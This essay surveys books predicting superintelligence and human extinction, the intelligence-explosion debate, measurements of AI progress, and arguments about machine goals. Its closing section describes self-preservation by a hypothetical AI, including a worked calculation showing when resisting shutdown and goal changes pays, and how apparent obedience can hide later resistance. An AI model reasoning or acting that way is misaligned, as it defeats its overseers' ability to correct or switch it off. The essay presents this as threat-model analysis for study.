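# Books on superintelligence and human extinction, and the objection that they leave social change out

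## The books and the argument they share

Since the late 1980s, a few scientists, philosophers and journalists have written popular books about what will happen to humanity once machines become more intelligent than people. Most of them expect the machines to keep improving quickly after that, and most expect people to lose control of the world or die. The first of these books was *Mind Children* (1988), by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. The best-known recent one is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI, a nonprofit, mainly did technical research into safe smarter-than-human AI until about 2022, when, as MIRI (2025) describes it, the staff turned to warning of the danger.

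A *superintelligence* is a machine that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of intellectual work. An *intelligence explosion* is a feedback loop in which machines design better machines, so that capability rises faster and faster. *Takeoff* is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* (2014) established much of this vocabulary, calls a takeoff fast when it lasts minutes to days and slow when it lasts decades. *Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. In a *takeover*, an AI system, or several together, gains control that humans cannot take back.

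Two possible outcomes are *sidelining*, in which humans survive but no longer decide anything important, and *extinction*, in which they die out. Writers easily blur the two. For example, *Artificial Intelligence and the End of the Human Era*, the subtitle of documentary maker James Barrat's 2013 book, could describe either.

### Forerunners

The worry is older than the computer. In Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), a traveller reaches a country with no modern machinery and learns the reason from an old treatise, "The Book of the Machines". The treatise argued that machines were evolving far faster than animals or plants and would eventually supplant the human race. It convinced the country's people, and after winning a long civil war against the machinists, the anti-machinists destroyed every invention of the previous 271 years.

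I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave the idea its modern form in 1965. In "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" he reasoned that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. Barrat's title, *Our Final Invention*, echoes that line.

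### What the authors expect to happen to people

Moravec expected machines to succeed humanity, and he was cheerful about it. In *Mind Children*, he describes the human race as "usurped by its own artificial progeny". The machines maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, and culture passes from one generation of them to the next without human genes. This succession doesn't require killing anyone. In the mailing-list post *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, Finney (1997) recalled Moravec's suggestion that machines living in space would leave the Earth alone for some time. Humanity would then be sidelined, but it is unclear how long the machines would stay away.

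Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, took a darker view of the same succession. He reasoned that people dominate other animals because people are more intelligent, so machines that are more intelligent than people will dominate people. The University of Illinois Press issued his *March of the Machines* in paperback in 2004, seven years after the first edition. The publisher presents the danger as real, says Warwick has taken it "out of the realm of fiction", and prints the *Daily Mail*'s description of the book as apocalyptic.

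Hugo de Garis, who built artificial brains for a living, predicted that humans would do the killing. In his 2005 book, billions of people die in a war over whether to build godlike machines. He treats extermination by the machines only as a risk, but that risk is why one side fights. He based the death toll on little evidence. In *The Artilect War*, a paper that condenses the book and shares its title, he extended a graph of three major wars: 1 million dead in the Napoleonic wars, 20 million in the First World War, and 50 to 100 million in the Second. From these he projected billions of deaths in a war late in the 21st century.

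In the books by Barrat, Bostrom, and Yudkowsky and Soares, the machine does the harm. Barrat builds his 2013 book around interviews with AI researchers and begins with a machine that improves itself past human control. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence could take over the world in pursuit of almost any goal, and that its makers must work out how to control it before the first one exists. Yudkowsky and Soares are the bluntest, writing that if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die".

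The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Stuart Russell consider a wider range of outcomes. Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) describes twelve possible futures after superintelligence arrives. In some people flourish, in one a machine keeps them like zoo animals, and in others they are extinct. In *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*, a review of Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), Dihal (2020) read Tegmark as mostly concerned with how a superintelligence might be horrible to people. She found Russell more practical because he explains how researchers can make the arrival of superintelligence beneficial. She complained that too many people write about this danger and too few about the harm that existing AI does.

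The inventor Ray Kurzweil also expects rapid growth but draws the opposite conclusion from it. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he forecast that machines would reach human-level intelligence by 2029 and that by 2045 people would have merged with their machines and multiplied their own intelligence. De Garis and Kurzweil debated the question in a BBC programme, *Human V2.0*, with de Garis as the pessimist.

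| Author and book | Year | What happens to humans | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, *Mind Children* | 1988 | Sidelining: machines carry culture on without them | Humanlike machines in about forty years |
| Warwick, *March of the Machines* | 1997 | Machines dominate them | A real threat, not fiction |
| Moravec, *Robot* | 1999 | Sidelining, as in 1988 | Forty years again, with doubts about the timescale |
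| de Garis, *The Artilect War* | 2005 | Billions die in a war over building the machines | War "likely" after 2050 |
| Kurzweil, *The Singularity Is Near* | 2005 | They merge with machines and thrive | Firm dates: 2029 and 2045 |
| Barrat, *Our Final Invention* | 2013 | Possible extinction | A warning about risk |
| Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | 2014 | Takeover, unless somebody solves control first | No date; rapid growth after human level most likely |
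| Tegmark, *Life 3.0* | 2017 | Twelve outcomes, from flourishing to extinction | Does not settle on one |
| Russell, *Human Compatible* | 2019 | Loss of control, if designers keep to present methods | Perhaps within his children's lifetime; avoidable |
| Barrat, *The Intelligence Explosion* | 2025 | AI beats them at everything | A warning about risk |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | 2025 | Extinction | Near certain if anybody builds it; avoidable if nobody does |

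The last column is hard to compare across rows because the authors are confident about different things. Moravec gave dates, which moved later with each forecast. In the preface to *Robot*, Moravec (1998) recalled thinking in 1978 that a crash programme might produce a humanlike machine in as little as ten years. In 1988 he expected one to run on a ten-thousand-dollar computer in forty years, or about 2028. In 1998 he expected one to run on a thousand-dollar computer in forty years, or about 2038. He added that his timescale was probably too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run.

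De Garis was inconsistent about how sure he was. In his paper, he called the war "likely". In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, an essay on a site of Kurzweil's writings, he saw "no way out" of it, but called the rise of the machines only "probably" inevitable.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a conditional claim. They are certain about what follows if somebody builds the machine, and they hope that nobody will. In the book they insist that they are not exaggerating for effect. Soares sounded a little less absolute in an interview a year later, Exame's *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026). He compared the title to a warning that everybody will die if the bus goes over the cliff. He allowed that a tree on the cliff face might catch the bus, but said that sensible passengers stop the bus before they argue about the odds.

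New books on the subject keep appearing. The journalist Garrison Lovely published *Obsolete* in 2026 and expects the default path to lead "toward dystopia or doom", depending on whether the machines obey their makers. In October 2026, Penguin Random House was taking advance orders for *Smarter Than Us*, by Geoffrey Hinton and Barss. Hinton won a Nobel Prize and did much of the research behind today's AI.

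### The reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Little, Brown published Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025, the same day that Barrat's second book came out. It was soon number 7 on the *New York Times* list for combined print and e-book nonfiction and number 8 for hardcover nonfiction, according to a post on the forum LessWrong, *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*. Sales are uncertain, but traders on a prediction market, Manifold's *How many copies of Yudkowsky and Soares' book will be sold*, estimated a 78% chance that the book would sell 20,000 to 99,999 copies in its first year. By March 2026, MIRI (2026) reported, Spanish, Italian and Bulgarian editions were on sale, Dutch, Brazilian Portuguese and Japanese ones had release dates, and a member of Congress, Brad Sherman, had held up a copy at a hearing. A British bookshop listed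 a Vintage paperback for 17 September 2026, and MIRI announced a giveaway of 1,000 e-books. Reviewers disagreed about the book. Tom Whipple in *The Times* found the claims credible and hoped they were wrong, and David Shariatmadari in *The Guardian* urged anyone who cares about the future to read it. Adam Becker in *The Atlantic* saw no scientific case in it, Jacob Aron in *New Scientist* called the argument fatally flawed, and Stephen Marche in *The New York Times* likened the book to a Scientology manual. Other reviews were mixed. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, wrote in *The Times Literary Supplement* that things are worrying, but much less so than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. Steven Levy of *Wired* found the scenarios too bizarre to believe but could not be sure they were wrong. Datta (2026), writing for an Indian newspaper, accepted the danger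 but dismissed the proposed international safeguards as wishful thinking. The bluntness that put some reviewers off was deliberate. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that some people who worry about AI prefer a cautious message that preserves relations with industry and government, while MIRI's staff think the public will respond better to a plain one.

### The argument in four premises

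The authors word their case differently, but most of it comes down to this:

1. Machines reach human level in every kind of intellectual work that matters.
2. They then improve rapidly until they are superintelligent.
3. Their aims do not include human welfare.
4. They win any conflict with people.

If all four hold, people lose control of their future, and probably their lives.

Early authors supported the claim about human level with arithmetic about hardware, and de Garis gives the simplest version. The brain has about $10^{11}$ neurons, each neuron connects to about $10^{4}$ others, and each connection signals at up to 10 bits a second:

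$$10^{11} \times 10^{4} \times 10 = 10^{16} \text{ bits per second.}$$

A hand-held device that stored one bit on every atom and switched each atom in a femtosecond (a quadrillionth of a second) would process about $10^{40}$ bits a second, or $10^{24}$ times the brain's rate. This figure covers only raw processing. De Garis conceded that the supercomputers of his day came close to the brain's rate while being "far from being intelligent by human standards", and he looked to neuroscience to supply the missing design. Yudkowsky and Soares argue from the AI systems that companies already sell. Engineers train these systems without fully understanding how they arrive at their answers, yet the systems have become more capable. The 2025 argument, unlike de Garis's, therefore does not depend on a theory of the brain.

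The claim of rapid improvement comes from Good's feedback loop. Bostrom added the term *recalcitrance* for what might slow the loop down, meaning how hard it is to raise a system's intelligence by one more unit.

The claim about aims rests on two ideas that Bostrom also named. The *orthogonality thesis* is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine need not be kind. *Instrumental convergence* is the idea that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. On this argument, an AI could threaten people without hating them. Soares told Exame that a far more capable AI would only have to compete with people for the same resources, and that people would lose.

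Yudkowsky and Soares use a chess comparison to support their claim about conflict. Someone playing against Stockfish, a leading chess program, can predict that he will lose, but not which moves will beat him. The comparison is fair on this point but less fair about starting positions. Chess players begin with equal pieces, and a strong human with enough extra pieces can still beat the program. In a conflict with AI, people would start with control of the power stations, factories and armies, unless they had already handed these over.

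Because the argument needs every premise, its probability is a product:

$$P = P(1) \times P(2 \mid 1) \times P(3 \mid 1,2) \times P(4 \mid 1,2,3).$$

A reader who gives each step a probability of 80% ends up with 41% for the conclusion, and one who gives each step 95% ends up with 81%. Moderate doubts about each step therefore combine into a large doubt about the conclusion. Even a low result would not show that people are safe, because it covers only this one route to disaster. De Garis's war could break out before any superintelligence exists, and machines could eventually surpass people through slow improvement.

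Each author relies on some of the premises much more than others. Moravec needs little more than machines that reach human level and keep improving, because people are then displaced by successors that do everything better. Warwick relies on the link between intelligence and dominance. De Garis needs only the prospect of human-level machines and enough people who fear what would come next. For Barrat and Bostrom, rapid improvement matters a great deal because it leaves no time to correct a machine with the wrong aims. Russell treats those aims as a design fault that engineers can fix, while Tegmark treats them as an open question. Yudkowsky and Soares rely most on the claims that the machines' aims will be alien and that people would certainly lose. Kurzweil accepts the growth in machine intelligence but avoids the conclusion by having people merge with the machines, which leaves no separate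 group of machines to fight.

Sidelining is therefore an easier conclusion to reach than extinction. Machines that serve their owners perfectly could still cause it if the owners let them make every important decision. Extinction also requires a machine to have a reason to take what people need to live, and the power to take it. So evidence that AI is replacing human work or judgement supports Moravec's forecast much more directly than Yudkowsky and Soares's.

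### The unchanged-society objection

According to the unchanged-society objection, the books place a machine from some way into the future in the society of the time when they were written. By the time anybody can build such a machine, laws, institutions, habits and the other machines in use will have changed, so a forecast that holds them fixed may be badly wrong about what the machine could do to people.

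The roboticist Rodney Brooks made this objection in a 2017 essay. It applies less to Moravec and de Garis, who both describe societies that change as the machines improve. The objection is also stronger if the takeoff is slow, because parliaments, armies and ordinary users would have time to adapt over decades, whereas in a takeoff that lasted a weekend they would have only what they had prepared beforehand.

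## The claim that machines will rapidly improve themselves

How long a takeoff lasts depends on how quickly machines improve once they can do their designers' work. Most of the books predict that progress will accelerate at that point, for a reason I. J. Good gave in 1965.

### Good's argument

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good argued in three sentences that machines will rapidly improve themselves. A machine that surpasses people at all intellectual work also surpasses them at designing machines, so it can build a better machine than they did. That machine can build a still better one, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so he did not mean the argument as a warning.

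Those steps don't establish the conclusion on their own. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper published by the research group Forethought, points out that Good left it implicit that the process can repeat. Repetition isn't enough either, because the gains could shrink each time. If the machines score 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, each is better than the one before, but none ever reaches 2. Good also didn't say how long each redesign would take, and a machine that needs ten years to build its successor would not cause an explosion in any ordinary sense.

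In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers dealt with the shrinking gains by restating Good's argument with the added premise that a rise in intelligence always brings a proportionate rise in the ability to design intelligent systems. As evidence, he compared Alan Turing with an average person. He took the gap in their design ability to be fairly small, yet Turing's work led to the computer and the average person's leads to nothing of the kind. The philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replied that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries remained, so it cannot show that the proportion holds through many rounds of improvement. Thorstad also objected that the example confuses intelligence with a talent for design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still unable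 to design a computer.

### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom put the same idea into a formula in *Superintelligence*:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

$I$ is the system's intelligence, and $dI/dt$ is the rate at which it grows. $O$ is *optimisation power*, the skilled effort applied to improving the system. $R$ is *recalcitrance*, the effort needed to raise intelligence by one more unit. At first the effort comes from the system's makers. As the system becomes a better designer it contributes more, and at a point that Bostrom calls the *crossover* it begins to supply most of the effort. After the crossover, $O$ rises with $I$.

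The simplest version sets $O$ equal to $I$, which gives $dI/dt = I/R$. Let $I$ start at 1 and measure time in years. What happens next depends entirely on $R$:

- If every improvement makes the next one harder, so that $R$ rises in step with $I$, the two cancel out. Intelligence grows by one unit a year: $I = 1 + t$.
- If $R$ stays at 1, growth is exponential: $I = e^{t}$.
- If every improvement makes the next one easier, so that $R$ falls as $1/I$, the equation becomes $dI/dt = I^{2}$. Its solution is $I = 1/(1-t)$, which becomes infinite after one year.

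| Time | $R$ rises with $I$ | $R$ stays at 1 | $R$ falls as $1/I$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 0.9 years | 1.9 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 0.99 years | 2.0 | 2.7 | 100 |
| 1 year | 2 | 2.7 | infinite |
| 3 years | 4 | 20 | no value |

People who disagree about rapid self-improvement disagree about which column of the table describes real machines. Observation can't easily settle this, because the three values after six months are 1.5, 1.6 and 2, and nobody can measure machine intelligence precisely enough to tell those apart.

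Bostrom's own calculation for falling recalcitrance uses somewhat different assumptions. As Thorstad reports it, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. Bostrom concluded that a fast takeoff, or a moderate one lasting months or years, was likely, and that nobody could rule out a slow one. He did not claim that intelligence would actually grow as it does in this calculation.

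Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, complained, not quite fairly, that Bostrom never mentions the possibility that recalcitrance might rise with intelligence. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, Bostrom expected diminishing returns from drugs, better diets and better organisations. He thought machines might be different because a program might lack only one key insight, a machine that had just learned to read well could absorb everything on the internet, and a project with a working system could buy more hardware to run it on.

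The guide's writer was not persuaded. If reading the internet or buying more hardware makes a machine better, its makers will presumably do both before it reaches human level, so neither will cause a sudden jump afterwards. Later events have supported the guide's point about reading, since companies train language models on a large part of the internet's text long before the models match people at everything. The missing insight remains possible, but, as the guide's writer noted, the same could be true of any research project.

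The equation must stop describing reality before the date when its value becomes infinite, and nobody expects a machine of infinite intelligence. Among other things, it leaves out the time each round of improvement takes, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the *generation time*. Rewriting the software around a fixed model can take seconds, finding a better way to train the next model takes months, and developing a new chip-making technology takes decades. The paper proves that growth towards infinity requires the generation time to shrink towards zero, however large the gain in each round.

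The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described in 1985 how machines could rapidly improve themselves. Suppose machine researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They run on those computers, so they now work twice as fast and the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Computer speed would become infinite after four years. If some step in each doubling always takes at least a month, speed would never become infinite, but twelve doublings a year would still multiply it by about 4,000.

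If one generation of machines needs some minimum time to produce the next, progress may follow a different course. It would begin at the pace of human researchers, accelerate as AI takes over their work, settle into steady exponential growth at the pace of the machines, and finally level off at some ceiling. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes this course as quite plausible. People would live through the accelerating stretch, when each year brings more change than the last, and its length matters more to them than whether the curve is technically infinite.

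### One project or the whole economy

Bostrom's formula describes one system, but a system could improve quickly while everything around it improves too. In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky, who was already writing about the dangers of AI, debated this in a long series of blog posts. They argued over whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, which they called "foom", and debated it again in person in 2011.

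Hanson expected AI to arrive the way farming and industry did. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises his view that many people invent and improve many technologies over decades or centuries, and each invention gives others something to build on, as gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways. Yudkowsky thought one project could leave everybody else behind, because an AI that improves itself also gets better at making further improvements.

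Much of the disagreement is about how many of its own inputs a project can produce. *Superintelligence 6* gives an example in which Google makes its search engine 10% faster and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. The company saves 0.05% of its working time, so it makes its next improvement 1.0005 times as fast, which is a very weak feedback loop. If Google also cooked its employees' meals, organised their thoughts and drove their cars, and did all of this 10% better, the employees might become nearly 10% more productive, and the loop would begin to matter. A real company buys most of what it needs from other companies, so it benefits from their progress and they benefit from its products.

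Hanson also asked why other tools that help people make tools had not already led to such rapid self-improvement. He pointed to Douglas Engelbart, who had proposed using computers to create a set of tools that would rapidly improve itself. When Hanson later reviewed *Superintelligence*, he still doubted that a single project could quickly match the capacity of the whole world.

Yudkowsky tried to make the question more precise in a technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), by treating it as a question about returns, meaning how much more thinking ability a system gets by reinvesting the ability it has. He distinguished an intelligence explosion from a general speeding-up of the economy, and a local explosion from one distributed across many projects. He presented the question as an open problem, much more cautiously than in his 2025 book.

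The answer depends partly on what the AI is improving. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguish three feedback loops with different time lags. A company that uses AI to write better training software can repeat the process on computers it already has, without anyone outside noticing. If it needs better chips, it depends on other people's factories, machine tools and power stations, and growth spreads to these suppliers as the company places orders. Yudkowsky's view is therefore strongest for software, and Hanson's for hardware.

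If Hanson is right, people will have worked with each generation of machines before the next one appears, and the economy will have reorganised several times. The objection that these books leave out social change is therefore stronger against a book that expects shared growth than against one that predicts a local intelligence explosion.

### Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

Thorstad argues that self-improvement will slow down because good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s, after adjusting for inflation, and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased agricultural research spending by more than 60%, while growth in crop yields fell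 by 15%. He thinks handing the research to machines would not help, because the problems themselves become harder.

His example from computing is Moore's law, the observation that the capacity of computer chips doubles about every two years. Bostrom supposed that a system might double in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort, in line with Moore's law and advances in software. If constant effort produces exponential growth, then each unit of improvement must take less effort than the last, and recalcitrance falls as $1/I$. The last column of the table above assumes this.

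Thorstad replies that the effort was not constant. Keeping Moore's law going took about eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. He adds that transistor counts are a poor measure of intelligence. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

The extra research effort weakens Bostrom's argument less than Thorstad supposes. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the number of transistors by about three million, while research effort rose eighteenfold, so each additional transistor took far less research effort. If intelligence grew in proportion to transistors, recalcitrance as Bostrom defines it would have fallen too.

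The point about intelligence is stronger. Thorstad cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that such comparisons depend on how performance is measured. Chess strength is measured in Elo points, and each fixed gain in Elo multiplies the odds of winning by a fixed factor, so linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in the odds of winning. Neither scale is obviously the right one for intelligence.

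AI might also speed up research without any one system becoming more intelligent. A company that makes its software twice as efficient can run twice as many copies on the same chips. Several recent economic models rely on this, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives their common form:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta\, C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

$A$ is the efficiency of the AI software, $C$ is the computing power devoted to research, and $\delta$ is a constant for the productivity of each researcher. The exponent $\lambda$ is at most 1, and is lower when researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. With $C$ fixed, the growth rate of $A$ rises without limit if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$. Growth is exponential if they are equal and slower than exponential if $\beta$ is larger. For example, $\lambda = 0.75$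 and $\beta = 0.5$ make $A$'s exponent 1.25, so growth is explosive. Raising $\beta$ to 1 lowers the exponent to 0.75, which makes growth slower than exponential.

Thorstad's examples show that $\beta$ is above zero, but he acknowledges that many models of an intelligence explosion already include diminishing returns. The explosion would be prevented if $\beta$ were above $\lambda$ for AI software, and his examples do not show that it is. However, the models describe a growing supply of equally capable workers, not a machine that far exceeds the best humans, as in Good's and Bostrom's arguments.

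Thorstad's other main objection is that bottlenecks limit how much a process can speed up. If nine tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth goes no faster, the whole process becomes only ten times as fast. For AI, the last tenth might be mining materials, building factories or generating electricity. The writer Kevin Kelly makes a similar criticism of the fast takeoff. He argues that thinking faster would not speed progress up very much, because slower processes would soon hold it back.

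This is a good argument against a machine becoming all-powerful within days, but a weaker one against losing control, because a tenfold increase in speed is already a lot when parliaments often take more than a year to pass one law. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that at ten times the human pace, AI would make a decade's progress every year, which would bring many of the dangers of an explosion even without one in the mathematical sense.

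Even real acceleration can stop. Thorstad recalls a 1960 model in which von Foerster and colleagues fitted the growth of the world's population to a curve that became infinite in 2026. The curve fit the data available then, but growth later slowed, and forecasters now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Chips are also running into limits, since transistors are only about ten times the diameter of an atom and factories cost billions. Such examples justify Thorstad's demand for strong evidence that rapid growth will continue through many rounds of self-improvement, but they do not show where it will stop. A limit far above human ability would rule out infinite growth but otherwise make little difference.

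Thorstad also argues that if superintelligence emerges slowly, rival projects will have time to compete and people will have time to learn and react. To keep predicting catastrophe, Bostrom and Yudkowsky would then have to explain why one system would still prevail over its rivals.

### Intelligence and its surroundings

A separate group of objections denies that a machine can become much more intelligent by working on itself alone. Benthall makes the case for prediction, on which other abilities such as hacking and persuasion partly depend. He considers an ideal reasoner that starts with some beliefs and revises them by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence. It has four ways to predict better:

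- It can calculate more accurately, until its calculations are perfect.
- It can calculate faster, until it reaches the limit of its hardware.
- It can start from better beliefs, but it has no intelligent way to choose them without evidence.
- It can gather better data, for which it has to deal with the world outside.

Only the last has no fixed limit, and how hard it is depends on the surroundings. Benthall concludes that self-modification alone won't produce an intelligence explosion, and that people worried about AI should pay more attention to who can store and use data.

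He is right that a sealed-off machine would soon run out of improvements. But his limits on accuracy and speed are those of a perfect system, and he does not estimate how far today's systems are from them. A system could improve a great deal before reaching either limit. The books also do not usually imagine a sealed-off machine. A company's AI already has access to large stores of data, can run experiments, and may have money to spend on hardware.

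François Chollet, an AI researcher, also holds that intelligence depends on its surroundings. He defines intelligence as the ability to learn a wide variety of skills efficiently. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains that this measures capability per unit of input, where the inputs include training data, computing power and any knowledge the designers built in. By this definition, a system that doubles its skills by using twice as much of every input has not become more intelligent. The definition shows how loosely Bostrom uses his $I$, for which, as Benthall notes, he gives no unit. But it is less reassuring than it may seem, because a machine that learned dangerous skills inefficiently would still have them.

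Benthall and Chollet do establish that an improving machine keeps needing data, experiments, chips and electricity from outside. People now control most of these. How fast the machine improves therefore depends partly on how willing governments and companies are to supply them, and Bostrom's formula has no separate term for that decision. He did note that restrictive regulation could raise recalcitrance, at least for computer emulations of the human brain.

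### What AI progress shows so far

AI capabilities have grown rapidly for five years. METR, a research organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI, wants to know whether that growth will now accelerate, because its risk estimates depend partly on how capable future systems will be (METR 2026). Its best-known measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person.

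Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gives figures for the length of tasks AI models can manage in *Automating AI Research* (2026), published in his newsletter, Import AI. GPT-3.5 managed tasks of about 30 seconds in 2022. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in 2023, o1 reached 40 minutes in 2024, GPT-5.2 reached about 6 hours in 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in 2026. The length doubled roughly ten and a half times in four years, or once every four or five months.

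The time horizon seems to be doubling faster. In its January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024, compared with about 196 days since 2019. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth. By May, METR had put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that the test's tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

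These figures are good evidence that AI can now handle much longer pieces of work, but weaker evidence about general intelligence. The tasks are mostly routine professional work on a computer, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that even an infinite time horizon would only mean perfect reliability on such tasks. A system with that reliability could still be poor at learning from few examples or having original ideas. The horizon also measures task length, not how fast the machine can build its successor.

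Anthropic has published more direct evidence about AI doing AI research. *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its software in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. It says that a system able to design and develop its own successor without people does not yet exist and is not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for. In September, Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research that Claude leads, which rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

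Those shares have grown strikingly, but they do not measure the speed of research. Suppose researchers spend half their time writing code. If AI did all the coding instantly, research would go only twice as fast, because the other half would take as long as before. Humans also supervised the work by Claude that the index counts, and Anthropic used its own models to rate that work. The company has a commercial interest in the result. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article on the debate, quotes Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School, who saw some marketing in the company's claims about self-improvement, along with a lot of sincere belief. It also quotes Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, who sees shortages of data and computing power as obstacles to self-improvement.

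Nine economists, two of them METR researchers, propose a stricter test in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). They observe that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any technology that contributes to its own progress, which could cover almost every technology in history. Their test is *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI systems can make AI progress accelerate without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and computing power. Rising time horizons are not enough to show this, because AI companies were adding chips and staff throughout the period, and some of the improvement came from that extra spending.

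The economists also distinguish self-sustaining acceleration from the full automation of AI research, which some writers have treated as enough to cause it. According to the equation for AI labour, a company could replace every researcher with software and still see progress slow down, if ideas became harder to find faster than the supply of AI labour grew. Anthropic's index could therefore reach 100% without an intelligence explosion.

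Better measurements of growth would not entirely settle the matter. Suppose some measure of capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that if this pattern continued, capability would grow faster than exponentially but would never become infinite. Later growth depends on how the returns to research change at levels of capability nobody has reached yet, and on how short the generation time can become. Companies can measure the generation time now, and the paper suggests that governments might require them to report it, especially for the long training runs that produce each new model.

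## Why the machine's aims would leave no room for people

A fast takeoff would make a machine very capable, but it would end in disaster only if the machine's aims conflicted with human survival. Bostrom gave two general reasons to think they might. Yudkowsky and Soares add a third, based on the way companies now build AI.

### Any goal, and the intermediate goals that follow

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defines intelligence narrowly, as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. His orthogonality thesis is that intelligence of this kind can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. There are a few exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a system that urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

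The thesis is only about which machines are possible. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist in our universe. Neither version implies that a hostile machine is likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that writers on AI exaggerate the danger by treating the possibility as a likelihood. The criticism is fair, although Bostrom did offer one reason to worry about likelihood. He thought that a machine with a simple goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, would probably be easier to build than one that valued human welfare.

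Instrumental convergence explains why even a goal that has nothing to do with people could be dangerous to them. Suppose a machine's only final goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. Several intermediate goals follow:

- It has a reason to stay in operation, because it calculates nothing once somebody switches it off.
- It has a reason to keep its goal. If engineers gave it a different one, it would calculate fewer digits of pi.
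- It has a reason to become more intelligent and to develop better technology, since better algorithms and faster chips produce more digits.
- It has a reason to acquire energy and materials for more computers.

People could switch the machine off, and they use energy and materials that it could use. The writers Ted Chiang and Adam Becker suspect that the books' authors are projecting their own motives onto machines, but the argument about shutdown and resources does not require the machine to feel greed or fear.

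Some invented numbers show how the reasoning works. Let the machine calculate a trillion digits a day, and let its operators plan to switch it off in 30 days. If it cooperates, it will calculate 30 trillion digits. If it resists, it has a 10% chance of running for another ten years, and otherwise they switch it off at once. Resisting then yields, on average,

$$0.1 \times 3{,}650 = 365 \text{ trillion digits.}$$

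The machine does better by resisting if its chance of success is above 30/3,650, or about 0.8%, and by cooperating if the chance is lower. The same goal can therefore produce obedience in some circumstances and resistance in others, and Bostrom warns against taking the obedience as a sign of safety. Such a machine would resist as soon as it expected more digits from doing so.

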